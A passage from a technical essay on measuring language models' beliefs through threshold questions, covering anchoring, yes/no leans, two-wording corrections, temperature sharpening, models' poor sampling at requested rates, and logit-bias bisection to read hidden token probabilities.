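Asking each respondent only one question removes the effect of earlier numbers, but in a survey of people it also loses the precision gained from follow-ups. *One-and-One-Half-Bound Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation* (Cooper, Hanemann and Signorello, 2002) proposed a compromise that keeps much of that precision. The interviewer first says that the cost will be between two amounts, then asks about one of them, chosen at random. The interviewer asks about the other only if the first answer doesn't already settle it, so someone who refuses the lower amount gets no second question. The second price is no longer a surprise, although both amounts can now act as anchors.

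We can easily ask a language model each question in a fresh context, but this doesn't prevent the threshold itself from shifting the answer, or prevent acquiescence, the tendency to say yes regardless of the question.

Researchers can detect anchoring by randomizing the starting values. Hurd and colleagues open their chapter with a remark by Kahneman that collecting bracket answers without varying the anchors is "criminally negligent". Hurd explains that the Health and Retirement Study changed many of its starting amounts between its first two rounds, so apparent changes in people's wealth could partly reflect the new questions. Comparing two language models would have the same problem if the questioner used different starting thresholds for each.

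Randomizing the starting threshold does not remove the bias by itself. If the contraction is the same as before and half the conversations start at 20 and half at 80, a follow-up at 50 gets a yes 29% of the time after the low start and 71% after the high one. The two errors cancel at the median, so the average there is the correct 50%, but they do not cancel elsewhere. At 65, the average is about 22%, while the true chance is 25% (assuming the top tenth of the distribution is spread evenly up to 100).

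Estimating the pull allows a better correction. Under a contraction, a follow-up threshold b after a starting value E really tests whether Y is above

(b − αE)/(1 − α)

The questioner can look for the α that makes the curves from different starting values match, and then move each answer to its corrected threshold. For example, if α = 0.3 and the conversation started at 80, the answer to a question about 65 moves to 58.6.

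This does not work for a shift when each context contains only one question, because the threshold is then the only number that can vary. A questioner could instead mention a random number before the threshold question, as in the wheel of fortune experiment. If the random number were the same before every question, a contraction would narrow the gap between the bicycle model's quartiles from 30 points to 21, while a shift would move both quartiles and leave the gap at 30. This comparison assumes that the thresholds have very little influence on the answers compared with the random number, as the second offer did compared with the first in Burone and Leitner's survey.

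A correction also has to account for when the first price affects people's values and how much that effect varies between people. *A model of the anchoring effect in dichotomous choice valuation with follow-up* (Lechner, Rozan and Laisney, 2003) allows the first price to change a person's value before the first answer, not only after it. Burone and Leitner found that a high first offer had less effect on people with a university education and on those who could easily imagine the choice. A single value of α would therefore correct some answers too much and others too little.

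Neutral wording is the simplest remedy for acquiescence. Respondents can't answer "Would it be less than $100,000 or more than $100,000?" with a yes. In the housing experiment, Hurd found that respondents placed more homes in the higher brackets under either one-sided wording than under the neutral one. The Health and Retirement Study later adopted neutral questions. Van Soest and Hurd think this wording makes it reasonably safe to accept the first bracket answer as given, but they still expect the starting amount to affect later answers.

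All these corrections assume there is an unanchored value to recover. Burone and Leitner question this for willingness to pay, since people may learn from the earlier questions or form their view while answering them. Hurd's work on homeowners suggests that asking for a figure before any threshold appears could settle it in advance. But the threshold answers may then only repeat that figure and add no information.

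## Do language models lean toward the threshold, or toward yes?

Most language models' estimates shift toward a number in the prompt, as people's do. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), Lou and Sun gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o high and low hints, and the answer was higher with the high hint in 151 of 162 comparisons. Some models lean toward "yes" and others toward "no", and the wording can change the lean.

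### When the number is the threshold

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked models questions such as whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500. After the model answered with one word, they asked for the number itself in the same conversation. They put 60 such questions to 11 models, usually 100 times with a high threshold and 100 times with a low one. Their anchoring index is the difference between the two median estimates, divided by the difference between the two thresholds. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6.

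| Model | Average index | Questions with clear anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% |

Clear anchoring here means a statistically significant difference and an index above 0.4. The averages slightly overstate the pull toward the threshold, because Huang and colleagues ignore the sign of each index and so also count estimates that move away from the threshold.

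The reasoning models did best, but not by much. DeepSeek-R1 showed clear anchoring on 19 of the 60 questions, compared with 22 for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. These models also differ in many other ways, so reasoning may not explain the gap.

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) varied how much each model reasoned about 30 management scenarios covering six biases. Five of the scenarios tested anchoring. The scenarios come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), whose anchoring test has the model compare a quantity with a given number before estimating it. Only anchoring went in the same direction as the human bias, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any model. However, the range of reasoning lengths was narrow. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 tokens of reasoning when allowed 8,192, and GPT-5.1 used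 about 118 whatever the limit.

Prompts can reduce anchoring a little. In Kraishan's test, telling the model to restate every number before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but five are too few for statistical significance. Huang and colleagues found that asking for careful thought had no effect on anchoring in Llama 3.1 8B. Asking it to first set out a standard for judging the answer cut the share of questions with clear anchoring from 38% to 19%, but only from 43% to 35% for Qwen2.5 7B.

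*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer models and another possible remedy, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one. The prompt said that an unrelated random-number generator had produced a number, asked whether the true figure was higher or lower, and then asked for an estimate. The number, which was the threshold, was thus presented as irrelevant. It was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5.

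Qwen3 8B scored 0.95 on a logarithmic version of the anchoring index when giving one estimate. The high threshold was 2.25 times the low one, and estimates given after the high threshold were typically about 2.15 times those given after the low one. Asking for five estimates cut Qwen3 8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

The small indices for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are weaker evidence of immunity to anchoring than they seem. In a pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol and two versions of Gemini 3.8 Flash had already learned so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for them. An anchor shouldn't shift a figure that a model has learned, just as homeowners who knew the value of their house resisted the starting amount. Belief distributions are most useful for quantities that the model hasn't learned.

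*Value Leakage* (2026) reports strong anchoring in a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8 with high reasoning. The model estimated quantities in questions that gave a threshold and treated one side of it as good. When "below" was good, its estimates were usually much higher with the threshold at the 80th percentile than at the 20th. But a model that favours the good outcome would also lower its estimate to get under a low threshold, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap.

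### When the number is irrelevant

Numbers unrelated to the question have weaker effects. Huang and colleagues put sentences such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before 40 questions, one of which asked for the weight of a pelican. By their criteria, the added sentences affected 13% of the questions for GPT-4o, 15% for DeepSeek-R1 and 5% for Qwen3 235B. These figures may be too high, because the measure counts changes in either direction, including ordinary variation between two answers.

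Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, used similar slot-machine sentences with 100 multiple-choice questions, each with nine numerical options. In the control prompts, a string of X's replaced the number. They calculated the mean answer from the token probabilities of the nine options. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a low number moved the mean down by 14% of the range of options, and a high number moved it up by 20%. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the shifts were only 6% and 2%.

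They also traced which internal connections carry the effect. In each model, low and high numbers work through almost the same connections, which somewhat supports using one formula to correct for both. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, changes which connections matter most, so an estimate of the effect in one version of a model may not apply to the next.

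Anchoring depends on a model's confidence as well as its knowledge. According to Owusu and colleagues, Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when they are accurate. Anchoring would then be weakest for narrow belief distributions and strongest for wide ones.

In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) used token probabilities to calculate how likely a model was to give each answer from "0%" to "100%", then took the mean answer. The prompts closely follow the wheel of fortune experiment, so the threshold is again an irrelevant number. Across six small, older models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, the higher threshold typically raised the mean by 7.17 points, which is 0.13 of the 55 points between the two thresholds. The corresponding figure for people in the original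 experiment was 0.36.

### Contraction, shift or copying?

None of these effect sizes distinguishes a contraction from a shift, because that requires comparing the width of the distribution with and without the anchor. Huang and colleagues' test always includes a threshold, so it can't provide that comparison. Owusu and colleagues' data come closest to allowing it because they include both a control and a full set of probabilities, but their main results are changes in the mean.

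Models might also copy the anchor. If a model repeats the anchor in 13% of its answers and ignores it in the rest, its mean answers under the two anchors will differ by 13% of the distance between them, which matches Valencia-Clavijo's results. Owusu and colleagues found that the answer option containing the anchor gained relative to the correct option in all four of their models, which fits either copying or a general pull toward the anchor.

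All these experiments measure the model's estimate when a number is present, not its answer to the threshold question. A more direct test would ask the threshold question in fresh contexts and compare the share of "higher" answers with the share of unanchored estimates above the same threshold, as Green and colleagues did with people. The two shares would match under a contraction and differ in the tails under a shift.

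### Yes, no and the order of the options

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts in several wordings. A neutral version might ask whether a contract clause is "valid" or "void", while others ask "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concludes that in English, models lean toward "no", whether that answer means agreement or disagreement.

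The published counts suggest the opposite. For the "disagree" wording, Braun compares the number of noes with how often the model chose the second option, "void", in the neutral version. But a no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means "valid", the first option. A simpler check is to add the yes rates for "agree" and "disagree", which should sum to 1 if the model favours neither yes nor no.

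| Model | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 1.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 1.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 0.98 |

By this measure, four of the five models lean toward yes in English, and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. Part of the excess in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma could come from sometimes misreading "disagree" as "agree". That mistake wouldn't explain the excess in Mistral and Llama 3.3, because they say yes to "agree" less than half the time, so it would push their sums below 1.

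Braun also found that models chose the first option less often when the choice became a yes-or-no question. A lean toward no or a preference for whichever option comes first could explain this equally well, because the neutral version always printed that option first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the model's verdict from its preference for a word and its preference for a printed position, which a single yes mixes together. Asking for reasoning changed these preferences without removing them.

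Other tests do find a lean toward no. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), some models said yes 15 to 20% of the time when asked whether using a software tool would be wise, and usually only 9 to 26% when asked whether using it would be unwise or a mistake, or whether to avoid it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports strong leans toward yes in some models and toward no in others.

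Contradictory answers are rarer on factual comparisons. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate contexts, for 4,834 question pairs. GPT-4o mini systematically contradicted itself on 13% of the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget on only two pairs. These figures count only pairs where accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. They would miss a steady 10-point lean toward yes, which would double the apparent size of a 10% tail.

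### Correcting the lean with two wordings

The sum of the two yes rates also provides a correction. Suppose a share λ of answers is yes regardless of the question, and the true chance of exceeding the threshold is q. (This λ corresponds to the guess rate γ in the hearing experiments, not the lapse rate.) The yes rates are

"Is it above?": λ + (1 − λ)q

"Is it below?": λ + (1 − λ)(1 − q)

and they sum to 1 + λ. In the bicycle example, the chance that ownership exceeds 80% is 0.10. If λ = 0.1, the model says yes to "above" 19% of the time and to "below" 91% of the time. The sum is 1.10, so λ is 0.10, and q = (0.19 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.10.

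Under this model, only the noes are sure to reflect what the language model believes. We can therefore get q more quickly by dividing the share of noes to "below" by the sum of the no shares for both wordings, which gives 0.09/(0.09 + 0.81) = 0.10. Averaging the two wordings, with a no to "below" counted as a yes to "above", gives (0.19 + 0.09)/2 = 0.14, which is still too high. With 100 answers to each wording, the corrected chance has a standard error of about 0.03.

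If the two yes rates sum to less than 1, the model leans toward no, and the yeses are the informative answers. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, in Argentina. It answered no 198 times out of 200. When asked whether the Salar is south of the river, it answered no 126 times out of 200. If the other answers were all yes, the yes rates are 0.01 and 0.37, and the corrected chance that the river is further south is 0.01/0.38, or about 3%. The Salar is in fact further south, so the correction recovers the right answer even though the model mostly answered no to both questions.

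A model can be biased even when its yes rates for "above the threshold" and "below the threshold" sum to 1. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.10 to the value being above the threshold, but say yes regardless of the question in 5% of runs and no regardless in another 5%. Its yes rates would then be 0.14 and 0.86, which sum to 1 but overstate the tail. The questioner therefore also needs questions with known answers.

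Second, the lean may be a constant added to the model's score for one word, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* treats it, rather than a fixed share of automatic answers. If that constant acts on the log-odds of yes, rates of 0.19 and 0.91 imply a true chance of 0.13, not the 0.10 that a fixed share would imply. With chance questions, this kind of lean moves the switch point up for "Is the chance above p?" and down for "Is the chance below p?" The midpoint between the two switch points gives the right probability if the noise is symmetric.

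Third, the wording may change the belief as well as the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models gave different release dates for the same film when the question was reversed, which made the same answer seem right both times. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found that models are less accurate when asked which of two things is smaller than when asked which is larger. If the model in the bicycle example has no lean but misreads "below" as "above" a tenth of the time, its yes rates at 80 will be 0.10 for "above" and 0.82 for "below". The correction will wrongly detect a lean toward no, although its result, 0.109, is only slightly above the correct 0.10.

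The two wordings should also cover every possible value. "Above 50" and "below 50" both exclude exactly 50, so any probability the model puts on that figure lowers the sum of its two answers and looks like a lean toward no. Replacing "below 50" with "at or below 50" fixes this.

Measuring the lean once and applying the result at every threshold may not work, although it would take fewer questions. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found that the bias in models' yes-or-no moral judgements was larger for stories about acceptable behaviour than for stories about violations. The lean could likewise differ between the middle and the tails of a belief distribution. It is safer to use both wordings at every threshold and to print the answer options in each order half of the time.

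### One conversation or many

Huang and colleagues' index roughly measures carry-over in a running conversation, because their models gave the estimate one turn after the threshold. If GPT-4o's average index of 0.34 reflects a contraction, its pull is slightly stronger than the 30% assumed earlier for the bicycle model. That 30% pull raised the bicycle model's yes answers at 65 from 25% to 36% after a first threshold of 80.

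The carry-over may come mostly from the threshold number. When Huang and colleagues traced which parts of the conversation influenced Llama 3.1 8B's estimate, the threshold mattered, but the model's own answer of "Higher" or "Lower" had almost no effect. However, they traced only six threshold questions in this one small model.

Earlier judgements do affect later ones in other settings. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested models that grade other models' work. Showing them earlier scores shifted the new ratings in seven of eight models, by 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the prompt also presented the task as a revision. *DERELAB* (2026) tested models in conversations where new facts sometimes change the correct answer. When the correct answer changed, GPT-5.1 kept its first prediction in 43% of conversations, while Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5 mini did so in 5% or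 fewer. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer on 36% of turns that added only irrelevant facts. Either kind of error would damage a bisection, by preserving an early mistake or by undoing correct answers.

Stated probabilities can also drift over a conversation. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five-turn conversations with single questions. On open-ended questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell from about 87% on the first turn to 78% on the fifth. Across all the questions, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant drift.

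Asking each question in a fresh context removes all of this carry-over, because every question is the first one the model sees. This loses little, since models often fail to hold a hidden value from one turn to the next even within one conversation.

The current threshold still affects a model's estimate when each question is asked in a fresh context. Jhang made every call this way, and Qwen3 8B's single estimates moved almost as far as the thresholds did.

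## Does the share of yes answers show how likely the model thinks something is?

Fresh contexts remove the influence of earlier answers, but the share of yes answers still may not match the probability the model assigns. If the bicycle model answers yes to "Is ownership at or below 35%?" in 25 of 100 fresh contexts, we can take F(35) to be 0.25 only if the model answers yes as often as it thinks the statement is likely to be true, and its answers could vary for other reasons.

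### Three curves from one belief

Under a *fresh-draw* account, the model answers each question by drawing a random value from its belief distribution and comparing it with x. The share of yes answers to "Is it at or below x?" is then F(x), the probability that the distribution assigns to values at or below x. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) similarly treats repeated estimates as samples and their scatter as a sign of the model's uncertainty.

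Under a *best-guess* account, the model compares the threshold x with a single estimate, here 50, that varies slightly between runs. The slope of the yes-share curve then measures this noise, as it does in perception research, and the questioner recovers only the median.

Under a *sharpening* account, the model's beliefs do set its answer probabilities, but training or the sampling settings push those probabilities toward 0 or 1. Any temperature below 1 does this. At temperature T, an answer with token probability p comes up with probability

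p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At T = 0.5, a token probability of 0.10 becomes 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or about 0.012.

The table gives the share of yes answers to "Is it at or below x?" under each account when the noise in the best guess has a standard deviation of 5 points.

| x | Fresh draw, equal to F(x) | Noisy best guess of 50 | Sharpening at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
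| 35 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 65 | 0.75 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 0.90 | 1.000 | 0.988 |

If the questioner treated these shares as the belief curve, the 80% interval would run from 20 to 80 with fresh draws, from 44 to 56 with a noisy best guess, and from 35 to 65 with sharpening.

If the temperature is known, a questioner can reverse the sharpening it causes. Temperature divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by T, so multiplying the log-odds of the observed share by T recovers p. The tails are still hard to measure. For example, when the yes rate is 0.012, 29% of batches of 100 questions will contain no yes answers.

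Some settings remove the tails completely. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) used the recommended settings for the Qwen3 models, which include a temperature of 0.6 and a *top-p* of 0.95. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to the stated level, and discards the rest. If the software applies the temperature first, a 10% chance of "Yes" becomes 2.5%. "No" then has 97.5%, which is above the 95% level, so the software discards "Yes". With these settings, the model always answers "No" when its original chance of "Yes" is below about 15%.

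One response curve can't show which account is right, because a narrow curve could also come from a narrow belief. A better test uses two quantities with the same middle but different spreads. Suppose the prompt says a machine draws a number from a normal distribution with mean 50, and the question is whether the number is above 60. The chance is 2.3% if the standard deviation is 5, and 31% if it is 20. With fresh draws, the yes rates would match those chances, while sharpening at T = 0.5 would produce rates of 0.05% and 17%. A noisy best guess of 50 would produce the same rate in both cases. For real unknowns, the questioner can compare the response shares with the results of chance questions at the same x.

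### Can models answer at a requested rate?

Fresh draws require randomness in the right proportions, and models are bad at producing it on request. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to output 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, in 100 separate calls for each p. At p = 0.45, Gemini 2.5 Pro output 1 in only 2% of calls. Its share of 1s was essentially a step function of p, near 0% below 0.5 and near 100% above it. Raising the temperature to the maximum of 2 had almost no effect. Seven other models also produced step functions.

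The models' reasoning correctly identified what the task required. In a genetics problem where the best strategy was to answer "A" 40% of the time, all five models derived this strategy but then almost never answered "A".

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same contrast in GPT-4o. The model described a 70/30 split correctly, but when asked for one outcome per call, it gave the more likely one in nearly all of 200 calls. A 70/30 split corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the two logits. On some targets the gap was above 14, and reducing it to 0.85 would require a temperature of about 17.

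Training accounts for much of this. Jang and colleagues asked three small models for a 70/30 split before and after instruction tuning. The table shows how far the models' answers were from that split.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 points | 2 points |
| Mistral 7B | 3 points | 30 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 points | 30 points |

A model that always gives the more likely answer is off by 30 points. Llama improved on this split, but all three models got worse on average across five targets. In OLMo 2, a model whose developers released every training stage, the average error rose at each stage after pretraining, from 0.24 to 0.44. The error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of outcomes. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language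 Models* (2026) likewise argues that training on rewards concentrates probability on preferred responses without making them correspondingly more accurate.

Sharpening doesn't explain every error. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, told Qwen2.5 1.5B that a coin had a 0.005 probability of landing heads. The model gave "Heads" a token probability of 0.678, whereas sharpening would have pushed it below 0.005. A preference for the word "Heads" is a more likely explanation. Training the model to match stated distributions reduced the probability to 0.041, still about eight times the stated value.

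Models also struggle to reproduce whole distributions. In *UnpredictaBench*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) gave models 448 descriptions of random processes and asked for one outcome in each of 100 independent calls. Their statistical test rejected a set of outcomes only if it clearly differed from the true distribution. GPT-5.4 passed on 15% of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5%, and the best model, Nemotron 3 Super, on 33%. Temperature mattered more here than in Yang and Zhang's test. On the text and code problems, Nemotron's average pass rate was 5% at a temperature of 0.1 and 40% at 1.2.

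Asking for many answers in one context improves the average but doesn't produce independent draws. When Yang and Zhang requested ten digits, each with a 15% chance of being a 1, most models usually gave exactly one 1. Independent draws would contain exactly one 1 only 35% of the time. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, asked for lists of hundreds of numbers and recorded the token probabilities at each step. Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3 usually gave a single number a probability close to 1 at each step, but their finished lists matched the requested shares much more closely than those probabilities did. These models were apparently adjusting each number to the ones already in the list, which they can't do when each answer is requested in a fresh context.

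### Uncertainty without instructions to randomize

Answering a value question doesn't require the model to behave randomly, so a model that can't imitate a biased coin might still give "Yes" a token probability of 0.75 when it is 75% sure that the answer is yes.

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, using US population statistics. In one method, they ask the model a question such as "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and read the token probabilities of the answers. In the other, they ask for the probability and offer ranges to choose from. A score of 0 means the model does no better than a uniform guess, and 100 means its distribution is statistically indistinguishable from the data. When the questions specified one characteristic of the person, such as age, the best models averaged 22 with the first method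 and 41 with the second.

Both methods test knowledge of the same statistics, so ignorance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But neither method worked well. On a selection of harder tasks, giving the overall population average for every group would have scored 46, higher than any model's score. The scores measure closeness to the truth, so they can't show which method better reflects what the model believes.

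Repeated estimates may still show which quantities a model is more uncertain about. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces a panel of human experts with language models, and reports that the spread of their estimates shows where disagreement is largest but not how large it is. Sharpening would have this effect, because it narrows every distribution but usually leaves the wide ones wider than the others. If each estimate were instead a best guess with the same noise for every quantity, the spread would not show where disagreement is largest.

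### A model with no number in mind

If models answer by drawing a value, they should be able to draw one when told to. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) told 17 models to think of an integer from 1 to 10 without revealing it. They then asked about each integer 200 times, in separate copies of the conversation. If a model has really picked a number, the ten yes rates should sum to 1, even if it picks some numbers more often than others.

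| Model | Sum of the ten yes rates |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| o4-mini | 0.030 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 |

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. Each number has only about a one in ten chance of being the secret, so "no" is always the best guess, and these models gave it almost every time. Even the sums near 1 were partly luck, because the sum can depend on how many numbers the model has to choose from. GPT-4o's sum was 2.18 with three numbers and 0.08 with twenty. In the bicycle example, a model that answered this way would say no every time if it saw a 10% chance that ownership exceeds 80%.

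A model's hidden choice can also change during a conversation. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model secretly chose one of ten numbers and answered another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers asked in a separate copy of the conversation which number it had chosen. GPT-4o's choice changed on 43% of turns, although the researchers found no contradictions in its answers. Turning on reasoning raised the rate of change from 38% to 54% for DeepSeek V3.1 but lowered it from 100% to 71% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

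*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model whose only memory is the visible conversation can't guarantee that its answers will stay consistent with a secret the conversation leaves open. If two secrets fit everything said so far, nothing records which one the model chose, so its next answer can't depend on that choice. Reasoning doesn't help if the interface discards it after each turn, but a private memory that lasts between turns does.

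For belief recovery, a model can make a new draw each turn instead of holding one for the whole conversation, as long as each new draw comes from the part of its distribution that fits its earlier answers. The bicycle model should say yes to "Is it above 35?" 75% of the time. If, after saying yes, it also says yes to "Is it above 50?" two thirds of the time, it will say yes to both in half of all conversations, just as it would if it had held one draw throughout.

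The questioner therefore needs accurate conditional answers, which models don't always give. In another of Huang, Sun and colleagues' games, the model was asked to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, for example by weight. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself after an average of 41 questions, and GPT-4o after 75. They attribute this mainly to the model having no stable hidden choice of object, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games when the prompt named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, compared with 86.5% without this help.

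### Better reasoning, less information

A model gets the most answers right by always choosing the more likely side. If there is a 75% chance that ownership is above 35%, a model that always says yes will be right 75% of the time. A model that says yes at random 75% of the time will be right only 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore encourages a step. Yang and Zhang suspect that reinforcement learning on questions with verifiable answers produced or strengthened the steps they found. In OLMo 2, the average error was highest after a training stage of this kind. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, the choices of stronger models also came closer to a step.

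Better reasoning may therefore make value questions less informative, because consistent best guesses reveal only the median.

Reasoning doesn't always reduce variety, because different reasoning can lead to different estimates. Without reasoning, Qwen3 answered 42 every time Gu, De and colleagues asked it for a random number from 1 to 100. In *UnpredictaBench*, reasoning slightly improved the scores of three of the four models tested. The fourth was Qwen3.5 35B, whose reasoning covered many values but whose final answers tended to repeat a single number, so counting those answers would miss much of the variety.

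### Asking the model to suppose

Bisection relies on consistent best guesses. A questioner can use the conditional questions from expert interviews, such as "Suppose ownership is below 50. Is it above 35?" If the model answers these correctly, seven answers locate the median to within one percentage point, and six more locate each quartile, for a total of 19. Estimating five points from response frequencies took 500 answers, each from a fresh draw.

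Evidence on conditional reasoning is mixed. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) gave models a list showing how often each combination of variable values had occurred. The models then estimated the probability of every combination, or the distribution of one variable given the value of another. In a separate task, they named the most likely value of one variable given the value of another. The table shows the results for lists of 54 combinations, with errors measured as total variation distance.

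| Model | Error, all combinations | Error, one variable given another | Correct likeliest value given another variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.198 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.006 | 0.177 | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0001 | 0.084 | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0004 | 0.084 | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0001 | 0.016 | 100% |

The errors were much larger for conditional distributions, but that task was also harder. To estimate the probability of a combination, the model only has to divide its count by the total. For a conditional probability, it also has to find the right combinations and add up their counts. The task in the last column is closer to a conditional value question, because the model only has to identify the likelier side. Including one worked example in the prompt substantially improved performance on the conditional tasks. But all the models struggled to generate samples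 from a conditional distribution, so the frequencies of their answers to conditional questions are probably unreliable too.

In Plečko and colleagues' tests, the best average score for stated probabilities fell from 41 to 33 when questions specified two to five characteristics of a person instead of one. The two sets of questions also differed in other ways, so the extra characteristics may not explain the whole drop.

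Neither experiment asks a model to suppose something about the unknown quantity itself. To answer the bicycle question, the model has to set aside the part of its belief above 50 and find the middle of the rest. It might instead keep its original estimate and move it just below 50. If its answers switch at 45 instead of 35, and at 55 instead of 65 when it supposes that ownership is above 50, the range between the quartiles will appear to be 10 points wide instead of 30. This could happen even if the answers are perfectly consistent.

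A questioner can check for this mistake by using the betting version of the question from expert interviews, which compares "below 35" with "35 to 50" without asking the model to suppose anything. Chance questions are another check, since they should give a 25% probability that ownership is at or below the point where the conditional answers switch.

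## Can threshold queries read the probabilities that an interface hides?

A questioner can change the scores the software uses to pick the answer, instead of changing the question to ask the model to suppose something. Some interfaces have a setting called *logit bias*, which adds a constant to the logit of a chosen token. Plaud and colleagues use it to test whether a hidden token probability is above a chosen level t, even if the interface returns only one word. They call this *one-bit threshold access*.

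### Moving the switch point

The token probability S of "Yes" is at least t exactly when the gap between the two logits is large enough:

z₊ − z₋ ≥ ln(t/(1 − t))

The questioner therefore adds −ln(t/(1 − t)) to the logit of "Yes" and decodes greedily, so the model outputs "Yes" if S is at least t and "No" otherwise.

For t = 0.8, the bias is −ln 4, or −1.386. Suppose the bicycle model gives "Yes" a token probability of 0.75 when asked whether ownership is above 35%. The logit gap is then ln 3, or 1.099. The bias changes the gap to −0.288, so the model answers "No", and S must be below 0.8. At t = 0.7, the bias is −0.847, which leaves a gap of 0.251, and the model answers "Yes". S is therefore between 0.7 and 0.8.

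Lowering the logit of "Yes" could cause the model to output a third token, such as "Probably". Plaud and colleagues prevent this by also adding 50 to the logits of both answer tokens, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. They tested the method with 4,000 queries to four open models whose logits they could read directly, and the output was correct every time.

This works like a chance question, except that t never appears in the prompt, so it can't act as an anchor and the model doesn't need to reason about probabilities. The value 35 is still in the prompt and can shift the answer.

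Repeating the query with different biases recovers S by bisection. If the search covers logit gaps from −15 to 15, eight queries narrow the range to a width of about 0.12. In probability, that width is about 0.03 when S is near 0.5 but only about 0.0001 when S is near 0.001, so the absolute error is especially small in the tails. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used logit bias to recover hidden logits, and OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder.

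Bisection needs greedy decoding. If the software samples at temperature 1 instead, a bias b makes the chance of "Yes" equal to 1/(1 + e^−(z₊ − z₋ + b)), which is 50% when b cancels the gap. A simple staircase procedure that adjusts b will find that point. QUEST, an adaptive method from perception research, would also work well, because the questioner knows the slope that QUEST normally has to assume. About a hundred answers near the 50% point would estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.2. If S is 0.01, the resulting standard error in S is 0.002, compared with 0.01 for a hundred answers sampled without a bias.

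### One query per event

Plaud and colleagues show that if the outcomes are known, one query per event is enough to measure how well a model is calibrated across many events, even without the probability of each one.

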